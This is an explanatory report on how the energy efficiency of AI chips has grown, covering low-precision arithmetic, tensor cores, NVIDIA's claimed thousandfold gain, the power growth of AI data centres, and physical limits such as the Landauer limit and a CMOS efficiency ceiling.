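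## Chip specifications and the effect of lower precision in AI hardware

The Green500 record has barely improved since 2024, but AI chips have kept getting faster and more efficient at low-precision arithmetic. No benchmark with a long history covers such arithmetic, so researchers calculate efficiency by dividing each chip's peak speed by its rated power, using figures from the manufacturer's datasheet.

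Peak speed is itself a calculation:

peak FLOP/s = arithmetic units × operations per unit per clock cycle × clock frequency

A chip reaches its peak speed only if every arithmetic unit has numbers to work on in every cycle. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), training an AI model typically uses 20 to 70% of a chip's peak speed, and common supercomputing workloads use 5 to 20%. Rated power is roughly the heat the cooling system must remove under heavy load, and a given program may draw a different amount.

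If chips always achieved the same fraction of their peak performance, their actual performance would improve at the rate their datasheets imply. But if programmers raised that fraction from 20% to 70% over a decade, actual performance would grow by an additional factor of 3.5, or nearly two doublings, that does not appear in the datasheets.

### Trends at 32-bit precision

The study covers 47 accelerators (chips built to do many similar calculations in parallel) that researchers commonly used for machine learning between 2010 and 2023. Epoch AI calculated the intervals below by refitting each trend to 1,000 random resamples of the chips.

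| Measure | Chips | Doubling time | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 speed | 45 | 2.3 years | 2.1–2.6 years |
| FP32 operations per joule | 43 | 3.0 years | 2.7–3.3 years |
| Memory capacity | 47 | 4 years | 3–6 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 47 | 4 years | 3–5 years |

In a second dataset of 1,948 mostly ordinary GPUs from 2006 to 2021, speed doubled every 2.3 years and efficiency every 2.7 years. So at FP32, machine-learning chips were faster than other GPUs but did not improve more quickly.

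Speed is efficiency times power, so the two doubling times imply that the power of a machine-learning chip doubled about every ten years. This figure is very uncertain and could be anywhere from six to seventy years within the intervals.

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read and write its main memory, has grown much more slowly than computing speed. At these growth rates, the number of operations a chip can do per byte read or written rises 3.6-fold in a decade. NVIDIA's A100, from 2020, can do about 156 16-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte, and its H100, from 2022, can do about 300. A program that does fewer operations per byte than this leaves part of the chip idle, so peak speed may increasingly overstate the speed such programs achieve.

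### Why the efficiency estimates differ

Published estimates of how fast AI chips are becoming more efficient range from 26% to 72% a year, although nearly all use the same kind of datasheet.

| Arithmetic | Chips | Growth in operations per joule | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | Machine-learning chips, 2010–2023 | 26% a year | 3.0 years |
| FP32 | GPUs in general, 2006–2021 | 29% a year | 2.7 years |
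| FP16 on tensor cores | Leading chips, to 2024 | 40% a year | about 2 years |
| FP16 | Data-centre GPUs, 2016–2024 | 45% a year | 1.9 years |
| Lowest precision available | Data-centre GPUs, 2016–2024 | 72% a year | 1.3 years |

The first three rows come from Epoch AI and the last two from *To Store or To Regenerate?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studies whether it is cheaper to store AI-generated images or regenerate them on request. Over ten years, the slowest of these rates multiplies efficiency by 10 and the fastest by about 230.

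Most of the difference comes from tensor cores, which multiply small matrices with a single instruction. FP32 ratings exclude them. Between NVIDIA's P100 (2016) and B200 (2024), FP32 operations per joule rose only about 1.7-fold, while 16-bit operations per joule rose 32-fold. The most efficient chip at FP32 in Epoch AI's 2023 study was NVIDIA's L40, at 302 gigaflop/s per watt, about five times as efficient as the newer B200. An FP32 trend is therefore a poor guide to chips whose designers put most of the silicon to another use.

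The estimated trend also depends on which chips are included, because the best chips may improve at a different rate from chips as a whole. The most efficient chip is not always the fastest. According to Epoch AI, Meta's MTIA performs up to 2.1 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, compared with up to 1.4 trillion for NVIDIA's H100, but the H100 is more than five times as fast.

Estimates of speed have the same problem. Epoch AI's figures for annual growth in chip speed range from around 20% for raw operations to roughly 60% for machine-learning performance since 2015. Its figure for 16-bit arithmetic is 36%.

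The newest update, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* from November 2026, gives efficiency growth of roughly 40% a year and a doubling time of 2.7 years. These figures are inconsistent, since efficiency growing 40% a year would double every 2.1 years, and a 2.7-year doubling time corresponds to only 29% growth. The 2.7-year figure matches the 2023 figure for GPUs in general, so it may be left over from the older study. But the update also estimates that the B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 did four years earlier. That is a doubling every 2.5 years, so 40% looks too high for recent chips.

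### One step and a slower trend

Zheng and colleagues divided each chip's rated power by its peak speed to get the energy per trillion operations. At FP16, this energy fell by 31% a year, which is equivalent to a 45% annual rise in efficiency (1/0.69 ≈ 1.45). This roughly agrees with Epoch AI's 40% but is not independent confirmation, because Zheng and colleagues took their chips from Epoch AI's dataset.

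| Chip | Year | Rated power | Peak FP16 speed | Energy per trillion operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 300 W | 21 teraflop/s | 14.14 joules |
| A100 | 2020 | 400 W | 312 teraflop/s | 1.28 joules |
| B200 | 2024 | 1,000 W | 2,250 teraflop/s | 0.44 joules |

Efficiency rose 11-fold in the first four years and 2.9-fold in the next four, so the doubling time lengthened from 14 months to 2.6 years. A single fitted rate does not show this slowdown. Continuing the fitted rate for another decade would make chips 41 times as efficient, while continuing the rate since 2020 would make them only 14 times as efficient.

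The large early gain came mainly from tensor cores, which the P100 did not have. NVIDIA introduced them in 2017 with the V100. According to Epoch AI's chip table, the A100 performs 16-bit arithmetic at 78 teraflop/s without its tensor cores, a quarter of its speed with them. At the same rated power, it would have used 5.1 joules per trillion operations without them, a 2.8-fold improvement on the P100. Tensor cores account for the remaining factor of four in the 11-fold gain.

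That factor of 2.8 is very close to the factor of 2.9 for the following four years. Three chips are a small sample, but they suggest that efficiency at a fixed precision doubled about every 2.7 years throughout, apart from one jump. If so, progress only appeared to slow after 2020 because the earlier rate included a one-time improvement, like the move from general-purpose to specialised chips.

Growth in speed also came to depend much more on higher power. From the P100 to the A100, speed rose 15-fold while rated power rose by a third. From the A100 to the B200, speed rose 7.2-fold and rated power 2.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, higher power accounted for about a tenth of the growth in speed in the first period and nearly half in the second.

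### Why fewer bits cost less energy

A simple multiplier circuit works like long multiplication on paper. It multiplies each bit of one binary number by each bit of the other and adds up the results. Two 8-bit numbers need 64 of these one-bit products and two 4-bit numbers need 16, so the energy the multiplier uses grows roughly with the square of the number of bits in each input.

To multiply two floating-point numbers, a circuit multiplies their fractions and adds their exponents. An FP32 number has 24 significant bits and an FP16 number has 11, so multiplying the fractions takes 576 one-bit products (24 × 24) at FP32 and 121 (11 × 11) at FP16. By this count, the multiplication should use slightly more than a fifth as much energy at FP16.

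The gain for a whole chip is smaller. A 2022 NVIDIA presentation hosted by the Association for Computing Machinery rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, 624 trillion with 8-bit numbers and 1,248 trillion with 4-bit numbers, all within 400 watts. Halving the width of the numbers therefore halves the energy per operation instead of quartering it. This is probably because the chip also moves the numbers, and the energy for moving a number falls only in proportion to its width. Chips also tend to keep running totals at a higher precision than the numbers they multiply.

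Switching to a lower-precision format can raise a chip's speed as much as years of ordinary progress. Epoch AI found that, compared with their own speed at FP32, machine-learning chips were on average about 8 times as fast with 16-bit numbers on tensor cores, 13 times with 8-bit integers and 18 times with 4-bit integers. At the FP32 growth rate, a 13-fold gain would take eight and a half years. Much of that gain comes from the tensor cores, though, and some from designers tuning their chips for the formats that AI developers use.

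Reducing precision cannot keep improving efficiency indefinitely, because a number must have at least one bit. Chip designers have already halved precision three times, from 32 bits to 4, and can halve it only twice more. If each halving doubles efficiency, the remaining two would give at most a fourfold gain, or about five and a half years of progress at a doubling time of 2.7 years.

Even this gain may not be achievable. A 16-bit format can represent up to 65,536 different values, an 8-bit format 256 and a 4-bit format only 16, so rounding errors grow quickly as the number of bits falls. Epoch AI thinks there is little or no room to go below the 4 or 8 bits that AI developers now use.

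The two rates from Zheng and colleagues already show this effect. Energy per trillion operations fell by 42% a year at each chip's lowest precision, compared with 31% at FP16. Over the eight years from the P100 to the B200, this difference compounds to a factor of four. The lowest precision halved twice, from 16 bits to 4, so the rule of thumb accounts for the whole difference. Once the formats stop shrinking, the faster trend should slow to the FP16 rate.

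### NVIDIA's thousandfold gain

Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, said at a conference in 2023 that the company's chips had become a thousand times as fast at AI calculations in ten years. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (NVIDIA, 2023), the slides for the talk, divides the gain among four causes. A later version, published by the US National Academies, adds the B200 chip and gives a 5,000-fold gain in twelve years.

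| Cause | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Number representation | 16× | 32× |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Manufacturing | 2.5× | 3× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| Larger chip | – | 2× |
| Product | 1,000× | 4,800× |

On a logarithmic scale, better number representation accounted for 40% of the thousandfold gain, while better manufacturing, including smaller transistors, accounted for only 13%. "By and large, the biggest gain we got was from better number representation," Dally said, according to StatNano (2023). In *Heeding Huang's Law*, a post on NVIDIA's blog, Merritt contrasts this with a generation ago, when engineers could rely on transistors becoming smaller and faster.

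Complex instructions save energy by spreading the energy overhead of an instruction over more arithmetic. According to the 2022 slides, one 16-bit multiply-and-add takes 1.5 picojoules (a picojoule is 10⁻¹² joules). If fetching and decoding the instruction and its data takes another 30 picojoules, a chip that does one multiply-and-add per instruction uses 31.5 picojoules for each. If one instruction triggers 64 of them, the overhead is less than half a picojoule each, and the total falls to about 2 picojoules, about a sixteenth as much. Further gains of this kind would be small, because the arithmetic itself would already take three-quarters of the energy.

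Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. It doubles a chip's rated speed if the user can set half the numbers in a model to zero, in a pattern the chip can recognise. The rating counts the skipped multiplications as if the chip had done them. That may be fair to someone who only wants the model's output, but the chip performs no more operations per second than before.

The starting point also uses a different unit. NVIDIA labels the vertical axis as 8-bit operations, but the K20X's figure of 3.94 trillion per second is its speed at FP32, while the H100's figure of 4,000 trillion is for 8-bit numbers with sparsity. At FP32, the H100 is 17 times as fast as the K20X, according to Epoch AI's table. The doubling time between the two chips is therefore one year by NVIDIA's figures and about two and a half years at FP32. Most of the thousandfold gain is real progress for AI developers, who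 no longer need FP32 for most of their work, but no single type of operation became a thousand times faster.

The later slides also report that efficiency rose 1,250-fold while speed rose 5,000-fold, so each chip must use about four times as much power. The chip's area only doubled, so power per unit area roughly doubled, whereas under Dennard scaling it would have stayed constant.

Dividing the efficiency gain by 32 for number representation and by 2 for sparsity leaves a 20-fold improvement over twelve years, or a doubling every 2.8 years. This estimate is rough because NVIDIA's factors describe speed rather than energy, but it is close to the trend in 16-bit efficiency excluding the jump from tensor cores.

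### Whether an FP4 operation should count the same as an FP64 one

One way to compare formats is to weight each operation by its number of bits. In a study of the performance that a dollar buys, Epoch AI uses such a measure, called Total Processing Performance:

Total Processing Performance = peak operations per second × bits per number

When speed is weighted by bit width, the A100 gets the same score at 16, 8 and 4 bits, because its speed doubles each time the number of bits halves. The weighting therefore removes the apparent gain from using the same chip at a lower precision.

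NVIDIA's Rubin is about a thousand times as fast at FP4 as at FP64. An FP64 number has 16 times as many bits, so Rubin still scores 66 times as high at FP4 after weighting speed by bit width. Most of the remaining gap exists because NVIDIA chose to give far more of the chip to low-precision arithmetic. The weighting also favors narrow formats in one respect, because a multiplier's energy use grows faster than its width.

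How to weight operations of different precision depends on the purpose of the comparison. A developer whose model gives equally good answers in FP4 and FP64 has no reason to value an FP64 operation more highly. But a single FP4 operation is almost useless to an engineer solving equations that need sixteen correct digits. For a long historical series, it is best to hold precision fixed, because any conversion rate between formats would be a matter of judgement. A comparison with the Landauer limit needs a measure closer to a count of bits.

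Even a well-weighted count of operations can miss improvements in how well chips perform the tasks people use them for. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Jason Li estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. His index also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Peak speed understated progress in this case, although it had earlier overstated progress because memory bandwidth grew slowly.

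### Growth by adding power in AI data centres

The energy efficiency on a chip's datasheet is far higher than what a data centre achieves. Chips account for about 40% of the power in an AI data centre, and servers, networking, cooling and power conversion use the rest. At its peak, a B200 performs about 2.3 trillion 16-bit operations per joule the chip uses, but 0.9 trillion per joule the whole data centre uses. Zheng and colleagues assume that a GPU runs at 40% of its peak speed, which reduces the figure to 0.36 trillion, about a sixth of the datasheet figure. This estimate is somewhat too low, because a chip running below its peak speed often draws less than its rated power.

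Computing capacity at these sites now grows more from added power than from more efficient chips. According to Epoch AI, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since 2024, and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. On a logarithmic scale, added power therefore accounts for 70% of the growth in computing capacity, and efficiency for the other 30%.

Liang (2025), in *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends*, describes the demand behind this growth. Training a leading AI model took about 10¹⁸ operations in 2012 and nearly 10²⁶ in 2023, a hundred-million-fold increase. Liang estimates that a single chip might improve by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in a decade. The lower figure already matches NVIDIA's most favourable count, so the higher one seems too optimistic. Even a 10,000-fold improvement would leave developers to make up another factor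 of 10,000 by using more chips and training for longer.

As of November 2026, the largest AI data center was New Carlisle, with about 1,037 megawatts of capacity for computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Amazon runs it for the AI company Anthropic. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 was second with 946 megawatts. These figures are estimates of capacity rather than measured consumption, and Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

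Colossus 2 has less power than New Carlisle but more computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts its computing capacity at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, which works out to about 630 watts of site power per H100 equivalent. A single H100 is rated at about 700 watts, not counting its share of the server and network. Site-level efficiency has therefore clearly improved, although by less than the number of megawatts has grown.

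The growth in power may be about to slow. If the power of the largest site kept doubling every ten months, it would reach about 3,600 megawatts by the spring of 2028. But the largest site Epoch AI expects by then, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, would have 2,263 megawatts, which implies a doubling every 16 months. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so builders should already have started on any larger site that will be ready by then. However, Epoch AI's list is incomplete, and companies may still expand existing sites.

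The ten-month trend cannot last very long. It would take a single site past 7 gigawatts, the capacity of the largest American power plant, in early 2029. By the middle of 2032, one site would need 120 gigawatts, as much as the entire US industrial sector used on average in 2025. Ostrovsky points out in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that companies could get around the limits of a single site by training one model across several. The total could then keep growing for longer, but the companies would still need the electricity.

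If the power of the largest site stopped growing, its speed could increase only as fast as its efficiency. Its speed would then double about every two years instead of every seven months, based on the two records since 2024, or every 2.6 years, based on the rate of improvement from the A100 to the B200.

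## Physical limits on energy per operation

A limit on efficiency would eventually limit how fast computers can get, unless they can keep drawing more power. Physicists and engineers have proposed several such limits, some many thousands of times as high as others. The lower ones apply only to chips made from today's kind of transistor, while the higher ones apply to any machine that erases information.

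### The Landauer limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer has to release heat when it erases information. His argument rests on entropy, which for a memory cell depends on how many states the cell might be in.

1. Take a cell that holds 0 or 1 with equal probability. Its entropy is k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.
2. Reset the cell to 0, whatever it held before. Only one state is now possible, so its entropy is zero.
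3. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2.
4. Surroundings at temperature T gain that much entropy by absorbing kT ln 2 of heat.

At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, kT ln 2 is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule could erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. Cooling the chip doesn't reduce the total energy needed, because a refrigerator uses at least as much energy to pump the heat out as the lower temperature saves.

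The same minimum applies to any step whose input one can't work out from its output. An AND gate that outputs 0 may have received two zeros or a zero and a one, so it has lost information. If a reset succeeds only with probability p, it erases less than a full bit and the minimum is lower:

heat ≥ kT[ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

At 80% success this comes to 0.19 kT. At 50% the reset has erased nothing, and the minimum is zero.

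### Experiments on single bits

A group in Lyon published the first direct test in 2012. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) gives the full account. The memory was a glass bead two micrometres across, floating in water. A laser beam jumped 10,000 times a second between two spots about a micrometre apart, which gave the bead two places to rest, the left for 0 and the right for 1. At full laser power, the barrier between them was more than 8 kT high, and the bead crossed it by chance only about once in 3,000 seconds.

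To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier to 2.2 kT, moved the water cell so that the drag pushed the bead to the left, and then raised the barrier again. They calculated the heat from the bead's recorded path and the known force, since no thermometer could detect so little heat. They repeated each version of the procedure a few hundred times, with pushes of 5 to 40 seconds.

Slower erasures released less heat. With t as the duration of the push in seconds, the measurements fitted

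heat = 0.69 kT + 8.15 kT/t

so a ten-second push released about 1.5 kT, twice the minimum. When the team let the fit choose the constant instead of fixing it at ln 2, it came out at 0.72 kT. Some individual erasures released less than the limit or even absorbed heat, which doesn't contradict Landauer because the second law constrains only the average.

The experiment had two weaknesses. The bead sometimes ended up on the wrong side, so the team averaged only over successful erasures. They also left out the heat from lowering and raising the barrier, which was about a tenth of the limit in simulations.

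Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, avoided the first problem by using a higher barrier of 13 kT. They filmed a fluorescent particle 200 nanometres across. Every ten milliseconds, a computer calculated the force that an imaginary pair of wells would exert on the particle and applied that force with electrodes. Extrapolating the results to infinitely slow cycles gave 0.71 ± 0.03 kT of work for a full erasure.

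They also ran a control, raising and lowering the barrier in the same way but without tilting the wells, so the particle could finish on either side. This erased nothing, and the work fell to 0.05 kT. The control shows that the work in the main experiment went into erasing the bit rather than into raising and lowering the barrier.

*Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (2026) cites later tests that used nanomagnets, a single atom, superconducting circuits and a levitated particle. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment that moved charge through a resistor without erasing information and released much less energy than kT ln 2.

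Unlike these devices, the silicon cell that Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (2025) tested in *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* is of the type used in DRAM, a computer's main memory. It stores a bit as charge on a capacitor, and in their version they could count single electrons. The heat from erasing a bit stayed above the Landauer limit even when they gave the charge unlimited time to settle, and it rose as they made errors rarer. Their model implies that an erasure with an error rate of about one in 500 releases 4.3 kT, six times that limit.

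Unlike the bead, which has two resting places, a capacitor connected to a wire has only one, so a stored 0 or 1 is always out of equilibrium. The energy that holds it there turns to heat when the cell discharges. Most electronic circuits consist of transistors and capacitors, so Shimizu and colleagues expect the same constraint to apply widely. If they are right, ordinary electronics can't reach the Landauer limit, no matter how slowly it runs.

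### Why a working switch needs more

Heat can flip a bit protected by an energy barrier of height E, with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT) at each step. If the barrier is only kT ln 2, this probability is one half, so the bit would be useless.

In a Tokyo lecture, *The Computing Machines in the Future*, Feynman (1985) considered an energy barrier of 80 kT. He imagined a billion transistors, each switching ten billion times a second for 30 years, or about 10²⁸ switches, and concluded that heat would not cause a single error. The printed lecture gives the failure probability as 10⁻⁴³, but e⁻⁸⁰ is about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. His conclusion still holds, because the expected number of errors is only about 2 × 10⁻⁷.

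The same calculation can be applied to NVIDIA's H100 chip, which has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 gigahertz. If a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, they switch about 2 × 10²⁷ times in total over five years, and a barrier of 63 kT would keep the expected number of errors below one. Engineers usually allow some margin. In *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026), Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues put the practical floor for error-free logic at about 100 kT per switch, or 0.4 attojoules (0.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules), which is 144 times the Landauer limit. They add that neural networks could run below this floor because they tolerate some errors.

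Faster erasure also takes more energy. *Improving the efficiency of finite-time memory erasure with potential barrier shaping* (2025) points out that any erasure in a finite time releases more than the minimum, and in both bead experiments the excess was inversely proportional to the time taken. How long an erasure must take to approach the minimum depends on how fast the device itself moves between states. Jun and colleagues' particle needed about 15 seconds to drift from one well to the other, and an erasure of that length released about 2 kT.

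Faster transistors use more energy per operation mainly because they need a higher voltage. A CMOS gate needs a supply of at least about 36 millivolts to work at all, but at that voltage a transistor passes only four times as much current when on as when off. Many circuits use the least energy per operation at around 0.2 volts, because below that they become so slow that the added leakage exceeds the switching energy saved. Fast chips use about 0.7 volts. Mamaluy and colleagues calculate a capacitance of 64 attofarads for one of the most advanced transistors, so CV² is about 31 attojoules (7,600 kT) at 0.7 volts and 2.6 attojoules (620 kT) at 0.2 volts. Today's switching energy is therefore far above what reliability alone would require, mostly because chips are designed to run fast.

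### A ceiling for CMOS chips

Ho and colleagues made the most detailed public estimate of how efficient a CMOS processor could become. They consider digital chips that store bits as electric charge, keep memory separate from logic and turn the energy of each switch into heat. For a 4-bit floating-point operation, they add the energy of the transistors to that of the wires:

energy per operation = N × Q + M × C × L × V²

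Here N is the number of transistors that switch, and Q is the energy each one uses to switch. M is the number of wires that charge, C is their capacitance per metre, L is their average length, and V is the supply voltage.

| Quantity | Range | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (Q) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | Earlier estimates of the minimum, about 7 to 240 kT |
| Switches (N) and wires (M) | 30 to 3,000 each | The circuit of a 4-bit multiplier |
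| Capacitance of wires (C) | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre | A tenth of today's value, up to today's |
| Length of wire (L) | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | Five times the spacing of transistors |
| Supply voltage (V) | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | Theory at the low end, an industry roadmap at the high end |

The number of switches comes from a design with 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders. It needs about 368 transistors, which Ho and colleagues round down to 300 because designers can merge some parts. Only about a tenth of the transistors in a typical chip switch in each cycle, which gives 30 switches. The upper figure of 3,000 assumes that control circuits multiply the number of transistors by ten and that nearly all of them switch. A tenfold overhead seems realistic, judging by the H100. Dividing its transistors by the 16-bit operations it completes in a cycle gives 148,000 per operation.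 Even if only a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that leaves about 49,000, ten times the 4,800 or so that a bare multiplier would need.

The wire length is the least certain input. Ho and colleagues infer it from the H100's power, which gives about 240 nanometres of wire per transistor, or five times the transistor spacing in the latest chips. They assume that this ratio will hold as transistors shrink. They also attribute all of the chip's power to wires, which overestimates the length, and assume a supply of 1 volt instead of about 0.7, which underestimates it. The two errors roughly cancel if wires use half the chip's power.

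The model omits leakage because modern transistors leak so little that it would add at most about a tenth to the energy use of the best-guess chip.

Because these ranges are so wide, Ho and colleagues used Monte Carlo sampling rather than a single calculation. They drew a random value for each quantity, calculated the energy, and repeated this many times. The draws were uniform on a logarithmic scale, so a value between 30 and 300 switches was as likely as one between 300 and 3,000. The quantities might also depend on one another in ways nobody has measured, so they were given correlations of random strength and direction, which widened the spread of results.

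The geometric mean of the results is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way. If every quantity is set to the middle of its range, the transistors and the wires each use about 0.05 femtojoules per operation, and the limit is twice as high. The sampled estimate is lower because the larger of the two energies dominates the sum, so a high value for either one is enough to reduce the efficiency.

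Ho and colleagues compare this limit with the H100, which performs 1.4 × 10¹² FP16 operations per joule, by assuming that energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits. An FP16 operation then uses 16 times as much energy as an FP4 one, so the limit becomes 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FP16 operations per joule, 207 times the H100's efficiency. They summarise the remaining room for improvement as 50- to 1,000-fold.

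The paper contains two errors that hardly matter. It gives kT ln 2 at 300 kelvin as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is actually the value of kT, but the range for the energy per switch comes from other studies and is far wider than this error. It also gives the best case for wires alone as 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule, but multiplying its own ranges gives ten times that.

### How firm the CMOS ceiling is

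The conversion between precisions affects the result more than either error. On real chips, halving the number of bits has roughly halved the energy per operation, not quartered it. If that held up to the efficiency ceiling, an FP16 operation would use four times as much energy as an FP4 one, and efficiency could improve about 830-fold over the H100. The square rule is reasonable for a chip stripped down to its multipliers, as the model describes, but then the H100 isn't a like-for-like starting point.

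Reliability, however, requires more energy per switch. At about 42 kT, the middle of the range, a chip the size of the H100 would make roughly ten errors a second. That rate might be acceptable for a neural network but not for a payroll program. Raising the energy per switch to 100 kT lowers the middle estimate by about 40%, which is less than one doubling.

The largest omission from Ho and colleagues' estimate is main memory. They count only the short wires around the arithmetic circuits, so their ceiling is best suited to calculations that reuse each number a great many times. Most programs would stop improving well below that ceiling unless memory improved as much as arithmetic.

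Later writers have mostly reused the estimate, and the two 2025 papers described here add no new evidence about the hardware. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, rounds the estimate to 5 × 10¹⁵, with a range of two standard deviations either side, from 1.6 × 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) adopts the 200-fold improvement as the limit of the current technology.

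The efficiency ceiling in Ho and colleagues corresponds to 0.2 femtojoules for an FP4 operation and 3.4 femtojoules for an FP16 operation. Katti and colleagues cite the same paper for a CMOS floor of about 100 femtojoules per operation and conclude that chips are already close to it, but that figure is closer to the energy an FP16 operation uses now.

Mamaluy and colleagues provide a partly independent check on the ceiling in Ho and colleagues. They estimate that multiplying two 8-bit numbers and adding the result to a total takes thousands of switches and at least 100 femtojoules in today's digital logic. If it took 3,000 switches, each using the minimum of 100 kT, the total would be 1.2 femtojoules, excluding wires. The ceiling in Ho and colleagues implies 0.9 femtojoules for an 8-bit operation, so the two estimates roughly agree. Mamaluy and colleagues doubt that better switches alone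 will save much energy. They favour analog circuits, which replace the thousands of switches with a few transfers of charge. Ho and colleagues' definition excludes such circuits.

### Feynman's factor of 10¹¹

In their history of energy efficiency, Koomey and colleagues cite Feynman for the claim that computers could in theory become 10¹¹ times as energy efficient as those of 1985. By their regressions, efficiency had improved by a factor of 4 × 10⁴ by 2009, which left a possible further improvement of 2.5 million times.

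The factor of 10¹¹ comes from the end of Feynman's lecture, where he imagines a computer that stores each bit in one atom and has transistors of three or four atoms. He estimated that a transistor of the time used between 10⁹ and 10¹⁰ kT per switch. Dividing that by 10¹¹ gives between 0.01 and 0.1 kT, which is below the Landauer limit, so only a machine that avoids erasing information could use so little energy.

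When an audience member objected that such machines would be slow, Feynman replied that ordinary ones work perfectly well at 80 kT, which would already allow an improvement of "at least 10⁷". This is the relevant figure for a conventional computer. The figure of 10¹¹ is not a true limit for his atomic machine, since he also said that it could use as little energy as one liked if it ran slowly enough.

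### When the trends would reach each ceiling

The table applies four of the growth rates from earlier sections to each ceiling. The Feynman rows start from 2009, and the others start from the H100, which dates from 2022.

| Ceiling | Room left at the start | Doubling every 1.57 years | Growing 40% a year | Doubling every 2.6 years | Doubling every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feynman, ordinary switches at 80 kT | 250× | 2022 | 2025 | 2030 | 2033 |
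| Feynman, atomic machine | 2.5 million× | 2042 | 2053 | 2064 | 2073 |
| CMOS, one standard deviation low | 41× | 2030 | 2033 | 2036 | 2038 |
| CMOS, central estimate | 207× | 2034 | 2038 | 2042 | 2045 |
| CMOS, one standard deviation high | 1,040× | 2038 | 2043 | 2048 | 2052 |
| 1,000 switches per operation at 100 kT | 1,700× | 2039 | 2044 | 2050 | 2054 |
| Landauer, 1,000,000 erased bits per operation | 250× | 2034 | 2038 | 2043 | 2046 |
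| Landauer, 1,000 erased bits per operation | 250,000× | 2050 | 2059 | 2069 | 2076 |
| Landauer, 20 erased bits per operation | 12 million× | 2059 | 2071 | 2083 | 2093 |

If energy efficiency improves by 40% a year, it would reach the central estimate of the CMOS ceiling about 16 years after the H100. If it doubles every three years, it would reach that ceiling about 23 years after the H100. Moving the ceiling by one standard deviation shifts these dates by five and seven years, respectively.

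*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) warns against comparing the Landauer limit directly with FLOP per joule, because there is no standard figure for how many bits an operation erases. Davidson and colleagues assume about ten for an 8-bit operation. The operation loses eight bits because it takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one, and they add a little for the intermediate steps. The same reasoning gives about 20 bits for an FP16 operation. But ordinary circuits also erase information at their intermediate gates, and a multiplier has hundreds or thousands of gates, so 1,000 bits is a better guess for a conventional chip.

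Published dates for reaching the limit vary for other reasons too. *Typical Numerical Values*, a page of University of Cambridge course notes, gives 2050, assuming that chips in about 2017 used a million times the minimum energy per operation and that efficiency doubles every 18 months. *Bit operations*, a blog post, finds that supercomputers became about 1,000 times as efficient in twenty years and puts the limit about fifty years away. The forum post *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs* discusses a wait of only ten to twenty years. On the figures in the table, the wait would be that short only if each operation erased something like a million bits.

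Supercomputers would reach the limit in 2082 if their energy efficiency doubled every 2.6 years (the slower growth rate) from JEDI's Green500 record of November 2024 and each operation erased 1,000 bits. Starting from the H100's FP16 rating instead gives 2069, mostly because an FP16 operation is simpler. Each tenfold increase in the number of erased bits per operation brings the date forward by almost nine years.

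Some of these extrapolations have already failed. At the rate of Koomey's law, computers would have reached Feynman's 80 kT in about 2022, but the best transistors still use about a hundred times that. In *The Future of Computing*, a set of slides based on the chip industry's roadmaps, Frank (2005) expected switches to reach 100 kT in 8 to 15 years and the Landauer limit in 15 to 30. He put the switching energy of the time at about 40 attojoules, and Mamaluy and colleagues give 30 to 50 attojoules for the best transistors of 2026. These two figures may not count the same parts of a transistor, so they don't prove that there was no progress, but the hundredfold drop Frank projected by 2020 clearly did not happen.

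### Reversible computing

The Landauer limit applies only to operations that lose information. In the 1970s and 1980s Charles Bennett of IBM and Edward Fredkin independently showed that a computer can do without such operations. Feynman's lecture describes a reversible gate with three inputs and three outputs. The first two bits, A and B, pass through unchanged. The third, C, flips only if A and B are both 1. A second identical gate undoes the first, so no information is lost, and circuits of such gates can perform any calculation.

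A reversible program still produces intermediate results, and clearing them would erase information. Instead, the machine copies out the answer and runs the calculation backwards to return the memory to its initial state. This takes extra steps, and storing the intermediate results takes extra memory. Feynman worked out a crude method that turns a program of 2ⁿ steps into a reversible one of 3ⁿ, so a program of about a million steps would need some 3,300 times as many. He had not looked for the best method and expected real programs to need far fewer. The Cambridge notes point out that some tasks, such as encryption and lossless compression, are reversible overall.

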